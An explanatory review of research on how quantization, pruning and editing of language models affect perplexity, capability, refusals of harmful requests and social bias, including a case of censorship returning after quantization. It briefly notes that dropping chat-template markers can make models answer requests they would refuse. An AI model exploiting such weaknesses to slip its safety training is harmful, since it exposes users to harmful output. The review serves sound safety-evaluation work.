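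A search for attacks can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the best attack found, but an unsuccessful search may only mean that the searcher gave up too soon. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't put an upper limit on the worst case either, because they leave out attackers who adapt. The developer could in principle support a claim such as "refuses at least 97% of requests like those in SORRY-Bench", but no list of prompts could support the claim "resists jailbreaks".

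### Testing the build that ships

Good test prompts don't help if they are run on the wrong build of a model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues present a method for finding out what a model refuses to discuss without starting from a fixed list of topics. They write the beginning of the model's reply so that it continues with a list of forbidden topics. They then check each topic with ordinary requests and use the refused ones to start the next round. One of the models they examined was R1-1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity (unrelated to the perplexity measure) had fine-tuned to discuss subjects censored in China.

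At 16 bits, the version with 70 billion weights discussed ten groups of topics that it refused to discuss at 8 bits. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version apologised and said it couldn't answer. The company's paid service behaved similarly. One of the company's engineers confirmed that the service ran a quantized version, although the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

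The company used a fixed benchmark to declare the model free of censorship. The benchmark was probably right about the 16-bit build it tested, which refused none of the ten groups of topics even under the paper's new method, but the company's customers were using a different build. The paper's comparison therefore suggests a different explanation from its introduction, which presents the episode as a case of a fixed benchmark missing what a search can find.

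This is a single case, and 8-bit quantization usually does much less. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant shift in refusals. One guess, from the forum post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, is that the fine-tuning had changed the weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding put them back. If the step is 0.01, a weight that fine-tuning moves from 0.500 to 0.503 does round back to 0.50. But a weight that moves from 0.503 to 0.506 rounds to 0.51 instead of 0.50, and this would happen to about three in ten weights that move by 0.003. Rounding would therefore scramble a small change more than erase it, though that might still be enough to break a delicate change.

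If that is roughly what happened, the same could happen to a fine-tune that teaches a model to refuse. Somebody could train a 16-bit model to refuse, test it thoroughly, quantize it and publish a file that no longer refuses. The final test therefore has to use the exact file that people will download, with the system prompt and default settings that come with it. Our developer did at least test her 4-bit copy as well as the original. Her results apply to the published file as long as she uploads that copy without first rebuilding it with a newer version of the software.

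## What perplexity measures, and which losses of capability it misses

The developer's fifth assumption was that if perplexity holds steady, so does capability. Her copy scored 6.45, against 6.40 for the original. These figures are averages over many thousands of tokens, and a capability may depend on very few of them.

### How to calculate perplexity

To measure perplexity, the software takes a text that somebody has already written and goes through it token by token. At each position the model receives the real preceding tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software records the probability of the token that actually does come next. The model never writes anything of its own. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave the first one a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on, then

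perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

which is the same as

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The second form is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities. At a perplexity of 6.40, the geometric mean is 1/6.40, or 15.6%, as if the model were choosing at random among 6.4 equally likely tokens. For the developer's copy, the mean is 15.5%.

Two perplexity figures are comparable only if they come from the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others. The models must also split the text into tokens the same way. Suppose two models give a passage the same total log-probability of −400, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. The first model's perplexity is e^2, or 7.4, and the second's is e^1.6, or 5.0, although they predict the passage equally well.

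Perplexity also depends on context length. The software cuts a long text into windows, and the model has little preceding text to use at the start of each one, so shorter windows generally give higher perplexity. Singh and colleagues used windows of 512 tokens in their study of quantized models, while *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used 2,048. Readers therefore can't compare perplexity figures between the two studies, even though both used Wikipedia text.

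Rounding a model's weights doesn't change how it splits text into tokens, so the developer's comparison is fair if she used the same text and window length for both builds.

### Cancellation and dilution

Suppose a text has only two tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 2. A modified model gives the first token 0.8 and the second 0.3125. The product is still 0.25, so the perplexity is 2 for both models, even though the modified one predicts the first token better and the second worse.

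Dutta and colleagues argue that something like this happens when people quantize models. They plotted how the log-probability of each token in Wikitext-2 changed under four quantization methods, and the changes looked like random noise spread evenly around zero. Such noise cancels out in an average, so in principle one could keep adding it, making the model's writing steadily worse, without changing its perplexity.

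They say the analogy seems good but may not be accurate. It can't be exact, because no probability can exceed 1. If the original model gave a token a probability of 0.9, the token's log-probability can rise by at most 0.105, but it can fall by any amount. The noise on such tokens has to be lopsided, which is presumably one reason why perplexity usually rises a little when people compress a model. But Singh and colleagues cite a study in which rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity, even though 18.7% of the internal features the researcher was tracking had degraded.

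A simpler problem is that averaging dilutes large changes on single tokens. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has a perplexity of 6.400, and the probability of one decisive token, such as the answer to a calculation, falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The average negative log-probability rises by log(9)/10,000, or 0.00022, and the perplexity rises to 6.401. Most people would round away that increase, even though the model has gone from nearly always getting the token right to nearly always getting it wrong.

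The perplexity of the developer's copy rose from 6.40 to 6.45. This could mean that every token became 0.8% less probable, which would rarely matter. It could also mean that 35 tokens in every 10,000 fell in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rest did not change. If those 35 were the names, dates and figures in the articles, the copy would have lost much of its factual knowledge.

### Confident models

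In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can get a text wrong and still have almost perfect perplexity on it. They consider a model that has to repeat a string of zeros and ones. If the model can copy one particular sequence, such as all zeros, correctly and confidently at any length, then at every length beyond some point there is another string that it copies wrongly, with a perplexity almost as low as on the first.

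This other string is the first one with a single bit flipped. The longer the string, the smaller the share of the input that one bit makes up, and by an earlier theorem, the less flipping it changes the model's output. On a long enough string, the model therefore repeats the original and gets the flipped bit wrong. This mistake lowers the total log-probability by a limited amount, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long string. If the model is at least 99% confident in every bit of the first string, its perplexity on the string it gets wrong eventually falls to about 1.01 or less as the strings get longer, where 1 is perfect.

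The proof assumes a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chat models, with a common method of encoding token positions. It also assumes greedy decoding and that no computed probability reaches zero. It doesn't establish how long the string has to be. A similar result holds for random sampling if the model is confident enough that it would rarely make an error anywhere in the string, but otherwise the result doesn't always hold.

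Veličković and colleagues also tried the task on a small model they had trained for it and on Gemma 3 4B. They compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the models became less likely to copy the final 1, while the perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy but followed the same trend.

The theorem concerns a single model, so it doesn't show that modifying a model damages it. The original could have the same fault. But it does show that a low perplexity doesn't prove that a model gets a text right.

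Their second result is about choosing between models, which is closer to our developer's situation. They imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. The logarithm of its perplexity is then

−a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

By this formula, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident looks worse, with a perplexity of 2.01. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of over 89% to look better. Underconfidence can also make a more accurate model look worse. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a slightly higher perplexity than one with 77% accuracy and 80% confidence.

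Overconfidence is a real fault, and a good measure ought to penalise it. But someone who wants to know how many answers are right needs a measure that counts them.

To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to say whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the length used in training, copies with lower perplexity scored better (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the relationship vanished, and the copy with the best score had one of the worst perplexities. This is a toy experiment, and the copies came from different stages of training, not from compression. But the developer also measured perplexity on one kind of text, Wikipedia articles, and wants to draw conclusions about others.

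### Lost facts, sums and definitions

Jaiswal and colleagues provided early evidence that real compressed models lose abilities in this way. They pruned and quantized several sizes of Vicuna, a family of open chat models. The compressed models still wrote fluently, and perplexity hardly changed until about half of the weights had been removed. But on FreebaseQA, a collection of factual questions, the models lost more than 5% of their original score under every pruning method by the time 30 to 35% of the weights had been removed.

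The pruned models had lost facts stored in their weights. Even with half of those weights gone, though, they could still find answers in a document included in the prompt, and could summarise text about as well as before. Wikipedia perplexity is badly suited to detecting this loss, because grammar and the preceding sentences are enough to predict most of the tokens in an article.

Quantization did less harm than pruning, although Jaiswal and colleagues report that even 8-bit models lost 8 to 10% on the factual questions. That loss is surprisingly large. Dutta and colleagues found that the same quantization method at 8 bits changed hardly any answers, though they used other models and mostly multiple-choice questions.

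In 2026, Ye and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B on financial tasks. Some tasks involved classifying text, such as judging whether a sentence was good or bad news. The others were an exam for financial analysts and three sets of questions that mostly required calculations from company reports. The original model averaged 65.4 on classification and 62.7 on the numerical questions. The classification average excludes a task on predicting share prices, where every version scored close to chance.

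| Build | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights pruned | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

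Perplexity ranks all six compressed builds correctly for classification, but it misranks GPTQ for the numerical questions. GPTQ has the second-best perplexity but loses more on these questions than either of the other 4-bit builds. Although its perplexity is better than AWQ's, it did worse than AWQ on all four sets of numerical questions, and by 8.9 points on FinQA, which requires several steps of calculation.

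GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text to decide how to round the weights. For this table, Ye and colleagues used Wikipedia text, and they also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. When they used financial questions as GPTQ's sample text instead, it recovered 3.0 of the 5.5 points. Choosing the rounding to suit Wikipedia probably helped perplexity more than it helped arithmetic, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

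This is only one reversal among six builds, and perplexity still separated the badly damaged builds from the rest. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, GPTQ again lost more than AWQ on the numerical questions, but only by about a point. But other evidence also suggests that calculation is fragile. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, Dutta and colleagues found that 12 to 30% of answers changed between right and wrong after one type of 8-bit or 4-bit quantization, compared with 2 to 4% on trivia questions. A calculation has several steps, and one wrong digit can make the final answer wrong.

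Singh and colleagues looked at vocabulary. They asked quantized models to define 429 rare English words and checked the answers against lists of synonyms. Two language models also judged every definition, and a person checked a sample of 65, agreeing with each of the judges on 62. The sharpest contrast is between two models in Q2_K, a very aggressive format that uses about 2.6 bits per weight:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise | Definitions lost |
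|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.71 | 11.16 | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 11.80 | 17.42 | 47.6% | 43.6% |

The Granite model often kept using words it could no longer define. Before quantization, it correctly described a dirge as a mournful song. Afterward, it denied that "dirge" was an official English word, but when asked to use the word, it wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe".

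Absolute perplexity was no better as a guide. Qwen2.5-3B at 3 bits and the unquantized Qwen2.5-0.5B split text in the same way and had almost the same perplexity (15.4 and 15.3), but the first could define 47% of the words and the second 68%.

Much of this is because the listed words are so rare. According to the word frequencies Singh and colleagues give, a typical word on their list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English. They measured perplexity on about 51,000 tokens, and most of the listed words probably didn't appear in that text. A model could forget the meanings of all those absent words without directly affecting its perplexity.

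These results are weaker evidence about our developer's copy than they might seem. A 45% rise in perplexity is much larger than a rise of less than 1%, and anyone who saw it would expect some damage. Singh and colleagues also found no significant loss of definitions in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M for any model with at least a billion weights. Two of the three smaller models did lose some, with Granite's 350-million-weight version losing 12.5%.

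### What perplexity is good at detecting

Perplexity is quick to measure, needs no questions with known answers, and immediately reveals a badly damaged model, as it did with Kaya's failed 4-bit build. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) needed such a measure for *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* because they made thousands of edited models, each with one altered fact, and couldn't run a full set of benchmarks on every one. They found that a single edit could occasionally ruin a model. This happened in 21 cases when they used an editing method called ROME on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

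In the worst of these, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751. (The starting figure is already high for Wikipedia text, probably because it was measured on separate sentences, which give a model little context.) The model's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, fell from 78% to 51%, about what guessing would give. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 68% to 0.1%.

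To check whether this pattern was general, they made 23 edited versions of each of three models, with perplexities ranging from nearly normal to about 50,000. In every model, scores on every other task they tried fell as perplexity rose.

Perplexity was also a better indicator of lost capability than a spot check common in model editing, which tests whether the edited model gives the same answers as before to a few unrelated questions. One edited copy of GPT-2-XL passed this check perfectly, although its perplexity was 6,275 and it did barely better than guessing on PIQA. Another failed the check completely, but its perplexity was normal and it did as well on PIQA as the unedited model.

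Singh and colleagues similarly found that their 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, which produced strings of digits and fragments of different scripts, had a perplexity of 21,797, up from 9. The working 2-bit builds they measured all had perplexities between 11 and 46. Across nine sets of builds, those whose perplexity rose most also tended to lose the most definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

Some evidence directly supports the developer's assumption. Yang and colleagues used ROME to make 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2, one after another. Perplexity rose by less than 1%, about as much as in her model, and scores on six tasks fell by only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points. With another editing method, perplexity rose from 37 to 100. The PIQA score fell by only 8 points, but the score on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, fell from 19% to 1%. Yang and colleagues say they intend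 perplexity as a way to watch for drastic changes, not as a precise measure of capability.

So a large rise in perplexity is a good reason to reject a build, but a small one does not justify accepting it. Rejecting a build on this basis makes most sense after quantization, pruning or narrow edits, which aim to keep everything else the same. Fine-tuning a model on legal letters may well make it worse at predicting Wikipedia but better at its intended task. Nobody has established how large a rise should rule out a build, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Granite suggest that no single threshold would suit every model and task.

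The developer's copy is probably about as good as the original at most ordinary tasks. Apart from Jaiswal and colleagues' pruned models, none of these studies found a big loss of capability with a rise in perplexity as small as hers. But she can't tell from 6.45 whether the copy is still good at any particular task, and her release note claims that it is good at all of them.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

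Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting a second number alongside perplexity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the modified build. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that really comes next. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two builds give to every token in the vocabulary. If the original gives token v a probability of P(v) and the modified build gives it Q(v), the divergence at that position is

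KL = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The usual figure is the average over all positions in the text. It tells us how much less probable, in log terms, the modified build would find text written by the original.

KL divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two builds give identical probabilities. A change at one position therefore can't cancel a change at another. Suppose the vocabulary in the two-token text example contains only two tokens, and the original gives each a probability of 0.5 at both positions. The modified build gives the correct tokens 0.8 and 0.3125, and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.6875. Its perplexity is still 2, but the KL divergence is 0.22 at the first position and 0.08 at the second, for an average of 0.15.

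In Dutta and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, KL divergence very closely tracked the share of answers that flipped between right and wrong (a rank correlation of 0.98). But they measured both on the same questions. A KL divergence measured on Wikipedia would not give the developer the same assurance about maths problems, and neither would perplexity.

Averaging also still dilutes large changes at single positions. If the original gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the copy reverses them, the divergence at that position is 1.76, but this adds less than 0.0002 to an average over 10,000 tokens. She could also look at the positions with the highest values, but some important changes would look small even there. If the original gives the right digit a probability of nearly 1 and the copy gives a wrong one a 5% chance, the divergence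 is only 0.05. Yet if she sampled each digit from the copy's probabilities, a calculation with 20 such digits would go wrong more often than not.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change is for the better. Suppose the original model gives a right answer and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.51 whether the copy raises the probability of the right answer or the wrong one to 0.9. To find out which has happened, the developer has to check the answers.

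## Cases where quality scores held steady and safety changed

A model could stop refusing requests altogether and still predict Wikipedia articles as well as before, because the articles contain no requests to refuse. The developer's sixth assumption, that safety holds steady if perplexity does, is therefore wrong, and her perplexity of 6.45 doesn't make up for her having tried only ten harmful requests.

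Perplexity could miss the change even on a text full of refusals. Suppose the text includes a 100-token refusal that begins with "Sorry". The original gives "Sorry" a probability of 60% and "Sure" 40%, while the copy gives them 30% and 70% and predicts the other 99 tokens as well as the original does. The copy's perplexity on this refusal is only 0.7% higher, a slightly smaller rise than the developer measured on Wikipedia. But with greedy decoding, the original refuses the request and the copy helps with it. The example is relevant to real models because Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's training to refuse is concentrated in the first few tokens of its replies.

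In 2024 Zhichao Xu, Gupta and colleagues argued in *Beyond Perplexity* that perplexity is a poor guide to safety after compression, and Kaya found that a build's loss of predictive accuracy did not predict the shift in its refusals. Quality scores might still be some guide to safety, because rounding disturbs all of a model's weights at once, and a disturbance too small to affect ordinary text may usually be too small to affect refusals. Several studies from 2026 make it possible to check this on more models.

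### Builds that scored well and refused less

Kadadekar compared 51 builds of six open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Six builds served as baselines, at 16 bits or the highest precision available. The other 45 were GGUF files at 2 to 8 bits and 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Each build answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

The study measured the coherence of a model's answers and their similarity to reference answers, using BERTScore to compare meaning and ROUGE-L to compare wording. None of these measures is perplexity, so the study tests a broader form of the developer's assumption, that a good quality score of some kind can replace a safety test.

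Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points and its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds met both conditions, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ. A tenth build, the last in the table, narrowly missed because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
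|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B, 2-bit GGUF | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Anyone looking only at the quality scores would probably have approved all ten builds. Two other builds, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored lower on quality and also refused less often, so a quality test would have caught them.

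These losses are too large to be sampling noise. Every change in refusal rate in the table is a whole number of replies out of 220, so the rates evidently come from about 220 of the 468 safety prompts. If so, the smallest loss among the AWQ and GPTQ builds is 27 replies. Even if 40% of all labels had flipped, chance would produce a shift that large less than 1% of the time.

The exact sizes of these changes are less certain. Kadadekar labelled refusals with both a language model and a search for refusal phrases, and the changes in the table seem to come from the phrase search. By the language model's labels, the largest change in any build was 57 points, not 68, and no 3-bit GGUF build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama would not count as a hidden danger. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten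 builds' categories.

An 8-point gain in quality from rounding a billion-weight model to 4 bits is also suspicious. The baselines appear to have been GGUF files running in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other software. If the programs formatted the prompts differently, that alone could have changed both the quality scores and the refusals. Chat models are trained with special markers around each turn, and leaving them out can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The paper doesn't rule this out, so the rounding may not have caused the whole loss in safety. Whatever the cause, anyone who ran these builds this way would get weaker refusals and a reassuring quality score.

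Kadadekar also asked whether a model's better-scoring builds were its safer ones. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the relationship was positive for some of the six models and negative for others. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six signs would agree in only one pairing in 32, so mixed signs are to be expected. The result suggests that no strong relationship holds across all six models, but it doesn't show that higher quality makes some of them less safe.

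More specialised shortcuts also failed. In every AWQ and GPTQ build, the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal had barely changed, even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. The damaged builds did tend to begin their refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar built a score from this that flagged all ten builds in the table and cleared 23 of the 45. But the score was fitted to the same 45 builds, and calculating it for a new build still requires sending that build harmful requests.

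### Perplexity and compressed working memory

The most useful evidence about perplexity comes from models with a compressed KV cache. As a model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far and uses them to choose the next one. This cache grows with the length of the conversation, so people often quantize it to save memory, leaving the weights unchanged.

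Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and refusals on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, with greedy decoding. The WildGuard classifier labelled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. The table gives their results at 16, 4 and 3 bits. The last column is their main measure, the share of the original model's refusals that became helpful replies after quantization.

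| Model | Perplexity at 16, 4 and 3 bits | Refusal rate at 16, 4 and 3 bits | Original refusals lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.86, 7.50, 62.12 | 93.8%, 91.9%, 47.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.73, 7.85, 11.72 | 99.0%, 98.8%, 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.43, 7.18, 30.96 | 93.1%, 94.4%, 96.3% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.22, 5.37, 7.04 | 63.1%, 61.9%, 63.5% | 15.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.02, 10.25, 12.02 | 98.1%, 98.5%, 97.3% | 0.0% |
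| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.70, 4.08, 9.55 | 72.7%, 72.7%, 77.5% | 10.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.54, 6.60, 27.41 | 96.9%, 93.5%, 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.52, 44,985, 69,767 | 99.0%, 10.0%, 19.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.71, 4.09, 13.47 | 98.8%, 99.0%, 98.1% | 0.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.30, 5.45, 6.66 | 91.9%, 88.5%, 74.6% | 5.4% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 4.59, 4.73, 11.00 | 94.8%, 93.8%, 94.4% | 1.8% |

According to the abstract, this kind of compression "can silently destroy safety alignment", but the changes in refusals don't show that Mistral-7B or Mixtral became less safe. The abstract's example is Mistral-7B, which at 4 bits lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. That percentage leaves out requests that the original model helped with and the compressed version refused. The published rates imply that Mistral lost 50 refusals and gained 44. If losses and gains were equally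 likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 60% of the time. Mixtral lost and gained about 40 each, so its refusal rate didn't change.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example. At 4 bits its perplexity also rose by 3%, but it stopped refusing about 26 requests that the original refused and started refusing only 8 others. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, or about 3% after allowing for the eleven models. At 3 bits its refusal rate was 17 points below the original's, and its perplexity was 26% higher. However, the 4-bit drop in refusals didn't appear on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, where the 4-bit version refused slightly more often than the original (47.2%, up from 44.1%).

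The largest drops in refusal came with rises in perplexity so large that anyone who measured it would have rejected the models. Qwen-2.5-7B went from refusing 99% of the requests to refusing 10%, and its perplexity rose from 6.52 to nearly 45,000. At 3 bits, the refusal rates of DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini fell by over 40 points, and their perplexities rose to about nine and five times the original, respectively.

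Between these extremes, perplexity was a poor guide to refusals. Gemma's perplexity rose by 52% at 3 bits, twice as much as Yi-1.5-9B's, but its refusal rate fell by less than one percentage point. Llama's perplexity nearly quintupled, and it refused more harmful requests than before. It also refused 30.4% of the safe requests in XSTest, up from 7.6%, so the high perplexity did reflect damage, but testing only harmful requests would not have revealed it.

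Xu and colleagues explain how compression could harm refusals while leaving most of a model's abilities intact. Each key or value has many components, called channels, and a few of these vary far more than the rest. If all the channels share one set of rounding steps, the steps have to cover the range of the widest channel. At 4 bits there are 15 steps, so if the widest channel spans 150 units, each step is 10 units, and a channel that spans only 4 units gets rounded to just one or two numbers. If that channel helps determine whether the model refuses, the model loses most of the channel's information.

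Some results fit this explanation. Gemma lost 92% of its refusals at 2 bits, but only 2.7% when each group of 64 channels had its own rounding steps. However, smaller steps should also help a model's other abilities, so this doesn't show that refusals are especially fragile. The paper estimates that refusals are 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the model's activity as a whole, but its main argument for that figure assumes that the activity behind refusals is much weaker than average.

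### Biased answers

The developer calls the model "safe" without qualification in the release note, and readers may take that to cover more than security requests. Two studies from 2026 examine whether quantization makes models' answers more stereotyped.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models on 12,148 questions from the BBQ benchmark. Each question describes people from different social groups but leaves out the information needed to answer it, so the right answer is always some form of "unknown". Each model answered every question at five levels of precision, with five random seeds per level, for a total of 911,100 answers. On average, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits.

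They then took the questions on which the 16-bit model had given no stereotyped answer in five tries, and counted how many of them each compressed version gave at least one stereotyped answer to. They compared these counts with perplexity on a collection of instructions and answers, which is closer than Wikipedia text to what a chat model handles.

| Model | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | New stereotyped answers, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit | New stereotyped answers, 3-bit |
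|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

In Rath and Maliakkal's table, perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits only in Mistral, though their text says it did so in all three models and that the changes in the answers are invisible to standard quality measures. At 3 bits, where the answers changed most, perplexity rose by 10 to 83%, which most people would notice. The comparison between Qwen and Mistral at 3 bits is stronger evidence against the developer's assumption. Mistral's perplexity rose far less than Qwen's, but it gave new stereotyped answers to almost three times as large a share of the questions, so somebody choosing between the two builds by the rise in perplexity would have picked the one whose answers had changed more.

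Some of the new stereotyped answers would have appeared without any compression. If the original model gives a stereotyped answer to a question 2% of the time, it has a 90% chance of giving none in five tries and a 10% chance of giving at least one in the next five. Rath and Maliakkal didn't run the 16-bit models a second time to measure this. But their 8-bit builds gave new stereotyped answers to only 0.1 to 0.9% of the questions, including any that arose by chance. The changes at 4 and 3 bits are much larger.

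Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized builds of ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on about 85,000 questions from 13 benchmarks. They did not look at perplexity, but they found that even where the overall bias score showed no significant change, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

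The 21% comes from a benchmark of open-ended conversations, where another model, Llama Guard 3, classified replies as biased or unbiased. When one of the researchers checked Llama Guard by hand on three other open-ended benchmarks, only 64% of the switches it reported were real. On two multiple-choice benchmarks that needed no judge model, 13 to 14% of answers switched. This is several times the 1.3 to 2.8% that Kübler and colleagues found when they reran an unmodified model, although their model and questions were different.

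The answers probably switched more often than they would from rerunning a model, but that doesn't mean the switches are harmful. Hua and colleagues found that answers switched mostly where the original model was already unsure. It switched on 10 to 20% of the original's least certain answers and, on most benchmarks, under 2% of its most certain ones. Any small disturbance would produce that pattern, and the study had no random disturbances like Kaya's for comparison.

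The overall scores provide better evidence of real change. About 18% of the comparisons between an original and a quantized build were significant at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance, and 11.4% remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The changed scores rose about as often as they fell. About 2% of scores changed at 8 bits, and 9 to 13% changed at 4 bits.

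Hua and colleagues also warn that a steady overall score can hide harm to particular groups. They report that biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in one build while those about men rose by 18.6% in another. In the introduction and conclusion, they present this as a contrast within a single model, but the first figure comes from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and the second from one with half a billion. Both figures are also extremes from many combinations of groups and builds, so chance has probably exaggerated them. Across all the quantized versions of the larger model, biased answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. The warning is still sound, since improvements for one group can cancel out harm to another in an average.

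### Builds that kept their refusals

Quantization often leaves refusals almost unchanged. In Kadadekar's study, which used a language model to label refusals, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.8 points in all twelve 5-bit and 6-bit GGUF builds. The same was true of the six builds in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M, although one of them failed the study's wider safety checks. Qwen2.5-7B apparently passed those checks in both its AWQ and GPTQ builds.

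The 8-bit results from Xu and colleagues are even closer to what the developer hopes for. Ten of the eleven models had almost exactly the same perplexity as before, and the refusal rates of all eleven stayed within 0.6 points of the original on AdvBench and within 2 points on HarmBench. In those ten models, the disturbance was probably too mild to affect either perplexity or refusals.

*QuantiBias* (2026) describes a model whose refusals held up under much heavier quantization. Between its 4-bit and 2-bit builds, the refusal rate stayed near 96%, and scores in maths and general knowledge stayed between 96 and 98%. Bias in its open-ended answers rose from 27.6% to 31.7% by one judge's labels. Neither the quality scores nor the refusal rate would have revealed this change.

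These findings deserve as much weight as the failures, but a small measured change doesn't establish equivalence. With 220 prompts and a flip rate of 5%, a measured fall of 2.7 points has a 90% interval that extends to a fall of about 5.2 points, so a build with that result would narrowly fail a 5-point equivalence margin. Kadadekar ran no formal equivalence tests and recommends the 5-bit format only as a starting point for review.

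### Why the results differ

Kaya and Kadadekar both tested a 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya found that it helped with jailbreaks about as often as the original, with an estimated shift of one point. Kadadekar found that it refused 23 points less often. These results could both be right, because the studies have little in common beyond the names of the model and the format.

A format's name omits details such as the sample text used to make an AWQ build. The number of bits isn't a reliable description either. *QuantiBias* measured several Qwen builds that used 11 to 40% more bits per weight than their labels implied. When Xu and colleagues stored Qwen-2.5-7B's working memory at 8 bits with evenly spaced steps, the model lost 0.2% of its refusals. It lost 7.1% with one of the 8-bit formats in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and 30.3% with another. Someone who read only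 that "8-bit compression is safe" could easily choose a format that removes many of the model's refusals.

The effect depends just as much on the model. The same 4-bit compression of working memory that ruined Qwen-2.5-7B hardly affected the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models.

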